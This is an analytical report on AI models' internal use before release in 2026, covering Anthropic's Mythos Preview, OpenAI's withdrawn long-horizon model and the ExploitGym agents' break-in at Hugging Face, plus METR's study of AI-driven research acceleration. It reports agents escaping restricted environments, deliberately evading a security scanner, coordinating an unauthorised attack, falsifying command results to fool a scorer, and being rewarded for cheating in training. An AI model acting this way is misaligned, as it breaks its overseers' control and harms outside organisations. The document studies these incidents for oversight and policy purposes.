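A law that required a single test before release could fail in the same way because, as Kwon and Casper warned, a model can change after the test. Requiring companies to test the exact version they intend to release would fix this for customers. It would do little about internal use, because staff start with the earliest usable version and switch to each new one, so a test before internal use would cover only the first version to be replaced.

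Anthropic partly avoided the problem in its tests for biological and chemical weapons risk. It ran automated tests on several checkpoints and reported the highest score for each test. Expert assessments took longer, so it ran them on an earlier checkpoint and used the automated scores to argue that the final model was no more dangerous than that one. An evaluator could do the same for hacking, running quick tests on every substantial update and longer ones when the quick tests' scores jump. The longer tests would still show only the minimum the model can do, because in AISI's simulations it kept improving up to the limit of 100 million tokens per attempt.

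### Where the hacking ability came from

Anthropic says it did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to hack. A post by its security researchers, quoted in Rathod (2026), describes the ability as "a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy". This is plausible, since a programmer who can work out why code fails can often work out how to make it fail. But the explanation doesn't identify which stage of training produced these improvements, because both pretraining and reinforcement learning can improve all three skills.

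Anthropic's description of the training process does not attribute Mythos Preview's hacking ability to any stage. It mentions pretraining on a mix of public, private and AI-generated data, followed by "substantial post-training and fine-tuning" to make the model a well-behaved assistant. DeepSeek published mathematics scores from before and after reinforcement learning, but Anthropic did not publish such scores for hacking. Mythos Preview is therefore not proof that reinforcement learning produced a dangerous skill.

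The difference between checkpoints provides some indirect evidence. The version that staff received in February already worked as an assistant in coding tools, so it had presumably been through at least part of post-training. Anthropic then changed the training several times in response to the incidents. If AISI's early checkpoint dates from those weeks, the later gain in hacking came after pretraining. Neither AISI nor Epoch AI dates that checkpoint, so this is an inference.

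### Whether the model was on trend

Several commentators deny that Mythos Preview was a surprise. In *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, calls it "right about on trend" for its size and computing power. He points out that people had predicted expert-level hacking by AI for years, and that the issue was prominent in the US government's AI Action Plan, which he helped to draft. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Gary Marcus uses a graph by the writer Ramez Naam to argue that the model was "not actually far off trend" on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number.

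Anthropic's own version of that index looks less smooth. The company found that its models' rate of improvement had recently risen by a factor of 1.86 to 4.3, depending on where the recent period begins. The trend rests on a small number of models, and Mythos Preview's score is uncertain because few benchmarks are hard enough to measure it precisely. Anthropic attributes the faster progress to particular advances by human researchers. It keeps the details secret, so outsiders could hardly have included those advances in a forecast.

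The departure from trend is clearer for hacking alone. Epoch AI combined about fifteen security benchmarks into a separate index and estimated that the April version of Mythos Preview was 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead. AISI measures progress by how long a human expert would need for the hacking tasks that a model can complete reliably. In November 2025 it estimated that this time was doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 it revised the estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then far exceeded both trends. AISI considers it too early to say whether they mark a new trend or an isolated break.

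These findings are compatible with those of Ball and Marcus, because a broad index can hide a jump in one skill. Suppose an index is the simple average of 20 skills. If 19 of them improve by 5 points and hacking improves by 40, the index rises by 6.75 points, which would look like a slightly better year than usual. The real indices use more elaborate statistics, but one skill still has only limited influence on the total.

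Epoch AI separates finding flaws from developing attacks that exploit them, and finds that Mythos Preview's large advance in hacking is mainly in the second. Reports of serious flaws at 21 organisations rose to 262 per cent above the 2025 average in May, but Project Glasswing had also brought up to $100 million in credits for using the model. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much funding. In curl, a heavily checked piece of free software, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no sign that it was better than earlier tools.

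Marcus may well be right about the overall index, and Ball is right that specialists expected AI to become good at hacking. But no one outside Anthropic, its testers and its pilot users could tell from that general expectation that the company was using such a model in early March. Ball himself recounts that the head of the Federal Reserve and the US Treasury secretary called an urgent meeting of bank leaders after the announcement. He also wants AI companies to be open about the most serious risks, and he supports specialised government testing and independent checks of their safety claims, so he does not treat the trend as a reason to leave them alone.

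### Who was surprised

The evidence that the hacking ability surprised outsiders is much stronger than the evidence that it surprised Anthropic. The company could see during training that the model would be very capable, and it measured the hacking ability before the public had heard of the model. Its researchers call the advance a "step-change", which describes the size of the gain but not whether they expected it. The published hacking results include no earlier forecast that would show whether they did.

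Anthropic says the model's behavior surprised it. Its staff discovered the worst incidents by working with the model, a situation that had been warned about a year earlier by Stix and colleagues, who proposed systematic assessment before internal use as a remedy. Anthropic had reviewed the model beforehand, so that remedy was only partly effective.

The six weeks of secrecy also gave the weights some protection against theft, a benefit that METR had acknowledged in 2025. A confidential notice to a government body would have reduced that protection less than a public announcement would have. Maheshwari and colleagues propose that developers write a risk report whenever they put a substantially more capable model into internal use, which for Mythos Preview was around 24 February. Officials could have learned from such a report that the model was unusually strong and that Anthropic had reviewed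 it for only 24 hours, but the report could not have described the incidents that followed.

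## OpenAI's unreleased models and the incidents of 2026

Anthropic published an account of Mythos Preview's misbehaviour on the day it announced the model. OpenAI had similar trouble that spring with models it had not released, but the public did not learn of it until the summer. On 20 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had withdrawn a model from its staff after several incidents. A day later, it announced that models under test had broken into Hugging Face.

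### The model OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI designed the withdrawn model to work on its own for very long periods. About two months before the disclosure, the company had credited it with disproving the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. A limited group of staff used the model under monitoring. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives two examples of what went wrong.

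One incident involved the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model found a better training method. It had been told to report results only on Slack, a workplace messaging service, but the contest rules ask for entries on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a way out of its restricted environment, then posted the method on GitHub. Earlier models had given up at that point. OpenAI calls this an internal evaluation but presents it as a lesson from internal use, so this incident also doesn't fit clearly into either testing or use.

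In the other example, the model tried to retrieve solutions that other systems had submitted privately. When a security scanner blocked the attempt, the model deliberately evaded the scanner and stated this both to the user and in its reasoning. OpenAI concluded that approving or blocking one action at a time is not enough, because a series of individually acceptable steps can have an unacceptable result.

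OpenAI suspended access and turned the incidents into new tests. It trained the model to remember instructions better during long tasks and added a monitor that reviews the whole session and can pause it. It then replayed a small set of tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the bad actions, though OpenAI gives no rate. In one case they missed, the model connected to other machines without good reason and tried to reach some that belonged to other employees. In another, it issued a command that could have stopped every process it had permission to stop, but the command timed out. OpenAI judged all the missed cases low severity and restored limited access several weeks before it told the public. It has reported no serious circumvention since.

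| Question | Withdrawn model |
|---|---|
| When did the behaviour occur? | GitHub posting by 14 May 2026 at the latest; the other incidents have no published dates |
| When did OpenAI know? | Soon after the posting, which it quickly closed |
| When did others know? | Some contestants saw the posting before OpenAI closed it; the public learned of the escape on 20 July |
| Had OpenAI released the model? | No |

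Transformer dates the GitHub posting to at least ten weeks before the disclosure. OpenAI gives no date, but several later contest entries cite the posting. One is a record of 2,930 steps by Anthropic's Opus 4.7, which Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reported on 14 May, 67 days before OpenAI's disclosure. The posting therefore came at least nine and a half weeks before the disclosure. OpenAI lists two slower records that also cite the posting and presumably came before Opus 4.7's, so ten weeks is likely but not certain. The dates also suggest that OpenAI had already closed the posting when it announced the model's mathematical result. According to Transformer, that announcement did not mention the misbehaviour.

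### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability with ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks. In each task, an agent (a model that can operate a computer over many steps) must exploit a particular flaw in a program and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally block such work to find out the most the models could do. It intended the agents to have no direct internet access and no contact with one another.

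METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on an internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could use in a version with full safeguards. OpenAI (2026) first called the research model "pre-release", but a week later corrected this to say that it was a prototype the company had never intended to release. The prototype's reinforcement learning began in May or June, around or after the time of the GitHub posting, so it was probably not the model that OpenAI had withdrawn earlier.

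On 8 July some of the agents gained access to the internet and set up an improvised message board. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on it, and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. These agents were a small minority of the tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched. At that scale, behaviour that appears in only a few per cent of runs can involve hundreds of agents.

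Impossible tasks were a major cause of the incident. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board came from that group. Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the flags without doing the tasks. But they had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym, and expected the automatic scorer to reject flags obtained by cheating. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, whereas OpenAI first said that they were after the solutions. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how an agent had obtained its flag, so the agents gained nothing from the attack.

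The agents did limited damage. OpenAI writes in its technical report of 26 August that they ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, gained full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no evidence of tampering with public models. Agents also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on other services. Separately, according to the technical report, they took over an application run by a customer of Modal, a cloud-computing company. Modal has confirmed that its own platform remained secure.

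Hugging Face discovered the intrusion itself, cut off access on 13 July and published its disclosure three days later. It had reported the matter to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) explains that Hugging Face knew an autonomous system of agents was responsible, but not which model powered it. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the intrusion had affected its own data.

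OpenAI's security staff received an alert on 19 July, when agents were breaking into the company's research systems. The next day, the staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and contacted Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials because of a break-in to its own systems, and the two companies realised they were probably investigating the same event.

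### Two months of warnings

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several signs of trouble and failed to act on others. The company's chronology supports this. On 12 May, during a training run, an agent that needed a missing file left a note for other agents on a server that supplies software packages. By 26 May, agents had reached the internet without permission and used people's exposed credentials to create material on Hugging Face. At about that time, an internal team noticed the agents' messages and some of the unauthorised internet access. OpenAI has found no evidence that the earlier Hugging Face activity was connected with the July attack.

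On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the package server to communicate. On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. On 4 July the agents' traffic took the server offline, and security staff discovered that someone or something had gained administrator-level control of it. They rebuilt the server, and hacking tests resumed on 7 July. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for that response were not aware of the message board or its significance.

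| Question | Earlier warnings | Hugging Face break-in |
|---|---|---|
| When did the behaviour occur? | From May 2026 | 11–13 July |
| When did OpenAI know? | One team in late May; responders on 27 June and 5 July | Alert on 19 July; link to Hugging Face on 20 July |
| When did affected parties know? | Package server's developer told of a flaw on 6 July | Hugging Face knew of the intrusion by 13 July and of OpenAI's likely role on 20 July |
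| When did the public know? | August | Intrusion on 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July |
| Had OpenAI released the model? | Not the research models in training | Not the main model; GPT-5.6 Sol was public, but with safeguards that the test copies lacked |

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) estimates that the company's current monitoring of models' written reasoning would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI already had such monitors on many training runs and most internal coding work, but not on these tests. Wider monitoring would probably help, but OpenAI had received alerts before the break-in, and in June the people who examined one decided to let the run continue. A new rule addresses this problem more directly by requiring responders to pause the activity after the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes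 that the alarm was false.

OpenAI also searched the research model's training records. In one run, agents tried to probe systems outside their tasks more often as reinforcement learning continued. The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. Training had sometimes rewarded misconduct by mistake. For example, one agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It obtained the original, copied it and received a high score, which reinforced the behaviour.

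OpenAI had the information it needed to notice the change in behaviour, but it measured the change only after the break-in, using monitors it had improved with hindsight. The change surprised OpenAI because nobody had been tracking it. These findings come from OpenAI alone, because its agreement with METR excluded the question of how the behaviour arose in training.

### Capability, conduct and harm

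News reports on the incidents conflated three claims that rest on different evidence: that the models had capabilities earlier tests had not shown, that they acted outside their instructions, and that they harmed outsiders before release.

The evidence that the capabilities were unexpected is mixed. OpenAI writes that its existing tests had not captured the withdrawn model's failures, and that earlier models had stopped where this one kept trying. This suggests greater persistence and some skill at finding flaws, but OpenAI has not published scores measuring the gain. AISI had already found that GPT-5.6 Sol could carry out long, multi-step hacking operations. In its first statement, OpenAI described the break-in as evidence that such abilities also work against real systems.

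The agents' joint achievements are better evidence of something new. METR judges that the group reached several goals that even long-running agents of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the others. A benchmark that scores each agent separately can't measure this kind of cooperation, even if an evaluator runs it many times.

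The models almost certainly acted outside their instructions. ExploitGym's instructions limited agents to the specified flaw, and one agent wrote of the attack on Hugging Face, "This is arguably unauthorized." When the attack began, 533 agents were already active on the message board, and more than 90 per cent of them soon joined in. A few refused on ethical grounds. One agent hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's servers, then went ahead after another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. OpenAI had trained its models to collaborate in some settings, so agents may have treated such messages as genuine instructions. That might explain their conduct, but OpenAI had authorised neither the messages nor the attack.

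The agents also tried to disguise their cheating. METR found falsified command results in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it examined, though all the falsifications were small tests of the technique. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, adds that the agents mainly tried to deceive the automatic scorer and only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

The Hugging Face incident certainly harmed outsiders. The GitHub posting is much weaker evidence of such harm, because OpenAI identifies no damage from it and other contestants benefited from the method. The phrase "before release" also needs qualifying, because OpenAI never planned to release the research model and GPT-5.6 Sol was already public. A release trigger would therefore never have applied to the research model. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's later experiments suggest that the customer version would have behaved very differently.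 With the standing instructions and software used in ChatGPT, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym fell by a factor of more than 100. These results are preliminary and come from OpenAI itself. If they are right, pre-release tests of the customer version would have revealed little about the risk from copies running inside the company.

Other developers and evaluators have had similar incidents. Anthropic's Mythos Preview posted details of its escape during a test, and METR mentions reports that other companies' agents improvised message boards. OpenAI has separately disclosed that its models accessed the public internet, under reduced safeguards, during hacking tests run by two outside partners. A law that covered only a developer's in-house use might not apply to such tests.

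### Correction without legal compulsion

OpenAI's defenders can point out that it withdrew a useful model when no law required it to. An OpenAI employee who posts under the name Roon wrote, in a comment quoted by Transformer, that it "bodes quite well for safety" that the company took down a well-loved system even though this somewhat hindered its own research. OpenAI argues that no fixed set of tests can anticipate everything, and that limited, monitored use lets a company find and correct problems before more people gain access. Anthropic's experience with Mythos Preview supports the claim about tests. Ball, whom OpenAI had recently hired as head of strategic futures, also sees the solution in measurement, monitoring, "an engineering mentality" and transparency.

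After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI also locked away the research model's weights, stopped training it and any models derived from it, and delayed other training. It invited METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, to investigate. The two organizations received about 1,300 transcripts, including the models' unedited reasoning. METR accepted no payment except free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis.

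This is a good argument in the case of the withdrawn model. Staff noticed the failures, stopped using the model and tested the fixes before resuming. A duty to notify a regulator might not have made them act sooner. But voluntary correction worked much less well a few weeks later. In late June, OpenAI staff let a test continue after discovering that its agents were communicating without permission. OpenAI had also built new safeguards for long-running models but deliberately left them off in the ExploitGym tests.

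Critics reply that outsiders had to rely on OpenAI's choice to disclose. This criticism is most persuasive for the GitHub posting, which the company knew about but didn't explain for roughly ten weeks. By then it had already restored the model's access, and nobody outside had been able to question that decision. By contrast, OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in late because, for more than a week, it did not know what its agents had done. It told the victim on the day it discovered the link and the public a day later, although state law may not have required it to report the break-in at all. A faster reporting deadline would therefore have made little difference. An earlier duty to report serious loss of control over agents, whether or not they had harmed anyone, might have drawn attention to the warnings of May and June.

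OpenAI also had to agree to what the outside investigators could examine. The agreed review period, 26 June to 13 July, left out the warnings in May and the later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. The agreement also excluded the quality of the company's safeguards and response. OpenAI could remove non-public information from METR's report, though METR states that no removal was important to its conclusions except where the report notes otherwise. The investigators spent six days on site and had to leave much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, whose analysis was often unreliable. Their findings about the agents' conduct are valuable but can't confirm OpenAI's account of who knew what, and when.

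The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has called for investigations with deeper access, which would also cover whether particular training runs caused the behaviour. A commenter on the forum version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* suggests that the law should compel companies to accept investigators after sufficiently serious incidents, on the model of the US agency that investigates transport accidents. METR acknowledges that its staff knew their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this influenced some of their drafting and editing decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. Investigators with a legal right of access would have less reason to worry about being invited back, but company staff might be less forthcoming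 with them than OpenAI's researchers were with METR.

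## METR's assessment of AI-assisted research at Anthropic

METR had much longer to study Anthropic than OpenAI. It spent about eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October 2026, assessing whether the company's models were speeding up the development of their successors. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI use probably accounts for most of the increase. If that is right, a model can change more during a few weeks of internal use than it could two years ago.

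### How one model speeds up the next

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides the work of building a model into engineering and research. Engineering means writing code, setting up computing systems and overseeing training. Research means choosing experiments, interpreting the results and deciding what to try next. Anthropic says Claude can already match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but is still much weaker at choosing goals.

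In a hypothetical example, a team wants to know whether a change to its reinforcement-learning method would help. A researcher picks the idea, and the in-house model writes the code, starts several small training runs, looks for faults and compares the results. The team adopts the change, and the next model is better at coding and at spotting flaws in experiments. That model can take over more of the same work and may also suggest which ideas to test.

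In each round, the whole project speeds up less than the tasks the model helps with. Suppose the project used to take ten weeks: four of coding, two of analysis, three of waiting for training runs and one of planning. A model that makes coding and analysis four times faster cuts those six weeks to one and a half, so the project takes five and a half weeks and the team works about 1.8 times as fast. Even if coding and analysis were instant, four weeks of waiting and planning would remain, which limits the speed-up to a factor of 2.5.

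Whether the gains compound also depends on how quickly improvements get harder to find. Suppose each generation of models makes research 1.3 times as fast. If each generation takes 1.2 times as much work as the one before, development time falls from 12 months to about 11, then to about 10. If it takes 1.5 times as much work, development time rises to about 14 months and then 16, even though the models help more each time. In July 2026 METR published a note by Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham about a paper that models whether this feedback could be strong enough for acceleration to sustain itself. A measured speed-up isn't enough to settle that question, because AI can make research much faster for a while without starting a runaway process.

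### How much of the research Claude does

In September 2026 Anthropic published an R&D Automation Index, which grades the part AI plays in the company's research and development. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* says the scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works fully autonomously. At AL4, AI "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a general instruction, under human oversight. Claude led 26 per cent of the measured work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. In more than 90 per cent of the work, it was at least a collaborator, which Boston 25 News' *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* describes as doing large chunks of work under close human direction. Claude had not reached full autonomy in any area Anthropic measured.

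Anthropic also reported that about 30,000 agents were working at once on its most-used internal platform. An automatic monitor checks each action before an agent carries it out. In August it blocked over 20,000 of more than a billion decisions, or about one in 47,000. A second system reviews the agents' activity afterwards, and about 50 high-priority cases a week reach human reviewers. The low rate of blocked actions might mean that the agents rarely misbehave or that the monitor misses much of their misbehavior. OpenAI's experience in July is a reason to take the second possibility seriously, although OpenAI had not applied its usual monitoring to those tests.

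The index is a useful record of how the work has changed, but it measures shares of work, which don't convert directly into speed. Staff may give Claude tasks that nobody would otherwise have had time for, which raises Claude's share without speeding up development of the next model. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no standard method for such measurements and that using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work is risky.

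The dates also limit what the index can explain. METR measured an acceleration from October 2025 onwards, but Claude still led less than 1 per cent of the work four months later, so the tasks it leads can't have caused the start of the acceleration. Closer collaboration between staff and models might have caused it, or something unrelated to AI assistance.

### What METR was able to see

Most outside evaluators test a finished model. METR examined the process that produces the models. According to the passages quoted by thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a newsletter article, METR had access to:

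- benchmark scores for internal models, with samples of the tasks;
- historical data on the efficiency of pretraining and reinforcement learning;
- measures of training compute and of spending on AI agents;
- headcounts, and records of which staff had contributed to which advances;
- staff surveys, counts of code written and documents on autonomous research by AI;
- forecasts of a future model's results.

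METR also interviewed about 15 key Anthropic staff. The two organizations had agreed on the scope beforehand and left out particularly sensitive topics. In a few cases, Anthropic refused to provide relevant information.

The internal scores included Anthropic's three newest unreleased models, which METR calls Models 2, 3 and 4. Models 3 and 4 finished training between August and October, according to The Indian Express, so METR was studying some of these models within weeks of their completion. AISI's first published results for Mythos Preview, by contrast, came from an outdated checkpoint.

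METR still depended heavily on the company. Two Anthropic researchers who specialise in measuring the acceleration collected data, did some of the analysis and commented on the work. METR considers them the two best-informed people on the subject, and outsiders could hardly have understood the records without their help. But Anthropic's staff could also have influenced which explanations METR considered. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR is funded by donations and, as at OpenAI, takes no payment beyond free use of a company's models. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public that month, and investors might welcome evidence of rapid progress even though it worried safety researchers.

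### The index and the result

METR's main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, known as the AECI. abstatisticalconsulting, in *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, explains that Anthropic uses Epoch AI's method but adds results from its own internal benchmarks. The method places models and benchmarks on one scale. In outline, it expects a model of capability *C* to score, on a benchmark of difficulty *D*:

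score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

The value *a* sets how steeply scores on a given benchmark rise with capability. If *a* is 0.2, a model 5 points above a benchmark's difficulty would score 73 per cent, and one 10 points above would score 88 per cent. Models 20 and 25 points above would score 98 and 99 per cent, so an easy benchmark can barely distinguish two strong models. A computer fits all the values at once to a large table of results, and each model's *C* is its score on the index.

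METR estimates that the scores of Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). By this measure, Anthropic made about as much progress in the past year as in the two years before it.

METR's overall judgement, which is less precise, is that the current pace is around twice that of March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3. METR uses those two figures to convey doubts that no calculation from the index could capture, although press accounts sometimes present them as a statistical interval. The judgement applies only to well-specified tasks. METR is less certain how far the acceleration extends to broader and vaguer ones, and members of its team disagreed.

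At a faster pace, a company makes more progress in each week of internal use. Suppose a company uses a model in-house for 12 weeks before releasing it. At 1.9 times the old pace, the company makes as much progress in that time as it used to make in about 23 weeks.

| Pace compared with the old one | Where the figure comes from | Old-pace progress in 12 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | Lower figure in METR's overall judgement | 16 weeks |
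| 1.5 | Lower end of the interval for the index | 18 weeks |
| 1.9 | Central estimate from the index | 23 weeks |
| 2.8 | Upper end of the interval for the index | 34 weeks |
| 3.0 | Higher figure in METR's overall judgement | 36 weeks |

Between quarterly reports to a regulator, a company working at 1.9 times its old pace would make nearly six months of progress at the old pace. These figures describe the company's overall rate of improvement. The model in use would improve by less, because much of the progress goes into the next model.

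### What the unreleased models changed

Anthropic had already published estimates of its own acceleration. The system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, gave a speed-up of at least 1.5, as thezvi notes. The later figure of 1.7, which METR raised to 1.9 by including unreleased models, comes from the card for Haiku 5.5. The Opus figure is a minimum, so it is consistent with the later ones, but it would have suggested a slower pace to a reader in September.

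The change from 1.7 to 1.9 is small compared with the uncertainty in either number. It matters more as evidence about whether, over the past year, Anthropic made one large jump with Mythos and otherwise continued at its old rate. thezvi argues that this account no longer fits once the internal models are included. He was always sceptical of it but considers it a valid reading of the public data. Opus 4.7 seemed to support it, because Anthropic placed that model only about one point above the old trend line, compared with nearly six points for Mythos Preview.

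The internal data also help convert index points into time. Anthropic had earlier put its old rate of progress at about 13.6 index points a year, and the new rate, 1.9 times as fast, is about 26. Brinton found an average gap of about 5 points between internal and public models, which equals about 19 weeks of progress at the old rate but only about 10 at the new one. If both rates are roughly right, a release delay of the same length now leaves the public model more points behind the company's best.

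This conversion is approximate because the index changes. In *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI*, abstatisticalconsulting points out that Anthropic estimated Opus 4.8's score from 11 evaluations, compared with 25 for earlier launches, and that this slightly shifted the published scores of older models. A ratio of two growth rates is less sensitive to such revisions than an individual score, if the analyst calculates both rates from the same version of the index.

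### The case that AI is the cause

METR had expected no large acceleration, because improvements usually get harder to find over time and past progress depended on increasing computing power. Sustaining twice the pace would therefore probably require a large increase in some other input, which METR had to identify.

METR had access to detailed measures of training compute, the obvious candidate for explaining the acceleration, and is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it. Anthropic's training compute could still have grown at a steady rate. If a company triples its training compute every year, and each tripling adds 5 points to an index, compute contributes 5 points every year. Its yearly contribution would rise only if compute grew faster, such as fivefold in one year. METR's statement also doesn't rule out increases in other uses of computing power, such as running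 more experiments or more AI agents. Running more agents is part of using AI assistance, so an increase there would support METR's explanation.

METR attributes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to the use of AI, according to Infobae, but stresses that the number is very uncertain. The percentage applies only to the increase in pace. If Anthropic now works at twice its old pace, for example, it would be working at about 1.2 times that pace without AI. METR thinks AI's contribution has grown over time and that other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. That agrees with Anthropic's automation index, in which Claude led hardly any research at that stage.

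Interviews and surveys at Anthropic were consistent with a doubling caused by AI. In informal Slack polls in October, staff who used the most capable internal model estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive on average. A few months earlier, users of Mythos 5 had reported about half that. METR regards the polls as very weak evidence because staff put little effort into their answers, and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

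The polls conflict with METR's result less than they appear to. If a model made half of all research work 12 times faster and left the other half unchanged, research overall would go about 1.85 times as fast. People answering a quick poll probably think of the tasks where they use the model most and forget the time they spend waiting for experiments or deciding what to do.

METR also had earlier reasons to distrust self-reports. IBM's *本当にAIでコーディングが速くなりますか？* describes a 2025 trial in which METR randomly assigned 16 experienced software developers' real tasks to be done with or without AI tools. The developers expected AI to make them 24 per cent faster and afterwards believed it had made them 20 per cent faster, but it had made them 19 per cent slower. The tools were far weaker than those of late 2026, so the slowdown probably no longer applies. The developers' error about their own speed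 is still relevant because they made it immediately after doing the work.

Counts of code avoid the problem of self-reporting, but they can mislead if lines of code become less useful or more verbose. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that this implies coding agents alone have more than doubled each researcher's effective output, assuming that a line of code is as useful and concise as it was before 2025. As a simplified illustration, suppose output is the product of code and other work, each raised to a power that reflects its importance. If the power for code is one third, eight times as much code doubles output, since the cube root of 8 is 2. If it is one fifth, output rises only about 1.5 times.

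Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with him, and that Claude checked the mathematics but no second person did. His assumption about quality is the weakest part, because models often write longer code than people, and staff may merge code they would once have thought not worth writing. If half of the new code added nothing, the eightfold increase would effectively be fourfold, and the first calculation above would give 1.6.

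### Reasons for doubt

METR acknowledges that Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 might have been unusually slow for reasons specific to the company, in which case a return to a normal rate would look like acceleration. Trends across the industry make this plausible. Epoch AI found that the best score by any developer on its public index began to grow about 90 per cent faster in April 2024, around the time that developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four measures of capability and found strong evidence of acceleration in three of them, which it again attributes to reasoning models.

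That earlier acceleration shows that a new training method can nearly double the pace without much research help from AI. If Anthropic was late to get the full benefit of reinforcement learning, part of its speed-up since October 2025 could be a delayed form of the same effect. Anthropic also credited human researchers with the advances behind Mythos Preview. But a delayed benefit should fade as the company catches up with its competitors, and METR saw signs that some growth rates had recently risen further. Another year of data would help separate the two explanations.

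The index also favours tasks whose answers are easy to verify, which are the tasks where reinforcement learning works best. Anthropic's models could be improving at twice the old rate on mathematics and programming but much more slowly at choosing a research direction. Anthropic says Claude is weakest at choosing goals. If this weakness remains the obstacle to full automation, the index might keep rising steeply while people still choose the research goals.

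METR thinks it might just as easily have underestimated the acceleration. The index has sometimes risen more slowly than the models' practical effects, and further automation could raise the pace again. METR found no major obstacle to progress over the next 12 months in algorithms, data or computing power. It is not confident in this finding because its view of the possible obstacles changed several times as Anthropic supplied more information.

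Two weeks later, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a study of public models, that the abilities most useful for AI research are also getting harder to measure. If tests fail to keep up with the models, evaluators will have to rely more on a company's internal records, which outsiders can see only by invitation.

Research at Anthropic has likely sped up, and AI probably contributes a good deal to that. The 80 per cent figure is much less certain than the finding that the pace has risen, because it depends on an estimate of how fast Anthropic would have progressed without its models. The claim that acceleration will continue until people are unnecessary is weaker still. Benjamin Todd, whom thezvi quotes, extrapolates Anthropic's automation figures to near-full automation by the end of 2027, but the trend he extends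 covers only a few months, and the last tasks to automate may be the hardest.

### Whether Anthropic has crossed its own threshold

Anthropic's voluntary safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, includes thresholds for models that speed up AI research. METR had criticised the company's handling of this risk before beginning the November study. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the relevant section of Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. The report relied on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions, among other faults. METR also objected that the report's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could fully automate it.

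The November findings support that last objection. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, and that fully autonomous contributions will likely matter more soon. A test that measures only whether a model can replace a researcher could therefore miss most of the current speedup.

On 5 November, METR published a second document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which examines Anthropic's August report on the models it had on 15 July. METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from those models was low, but thinks it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further after reading her colleagues' study alongside the policy, writing that "it looks like the 'dramatic acceleration' threshold has already been crossed."

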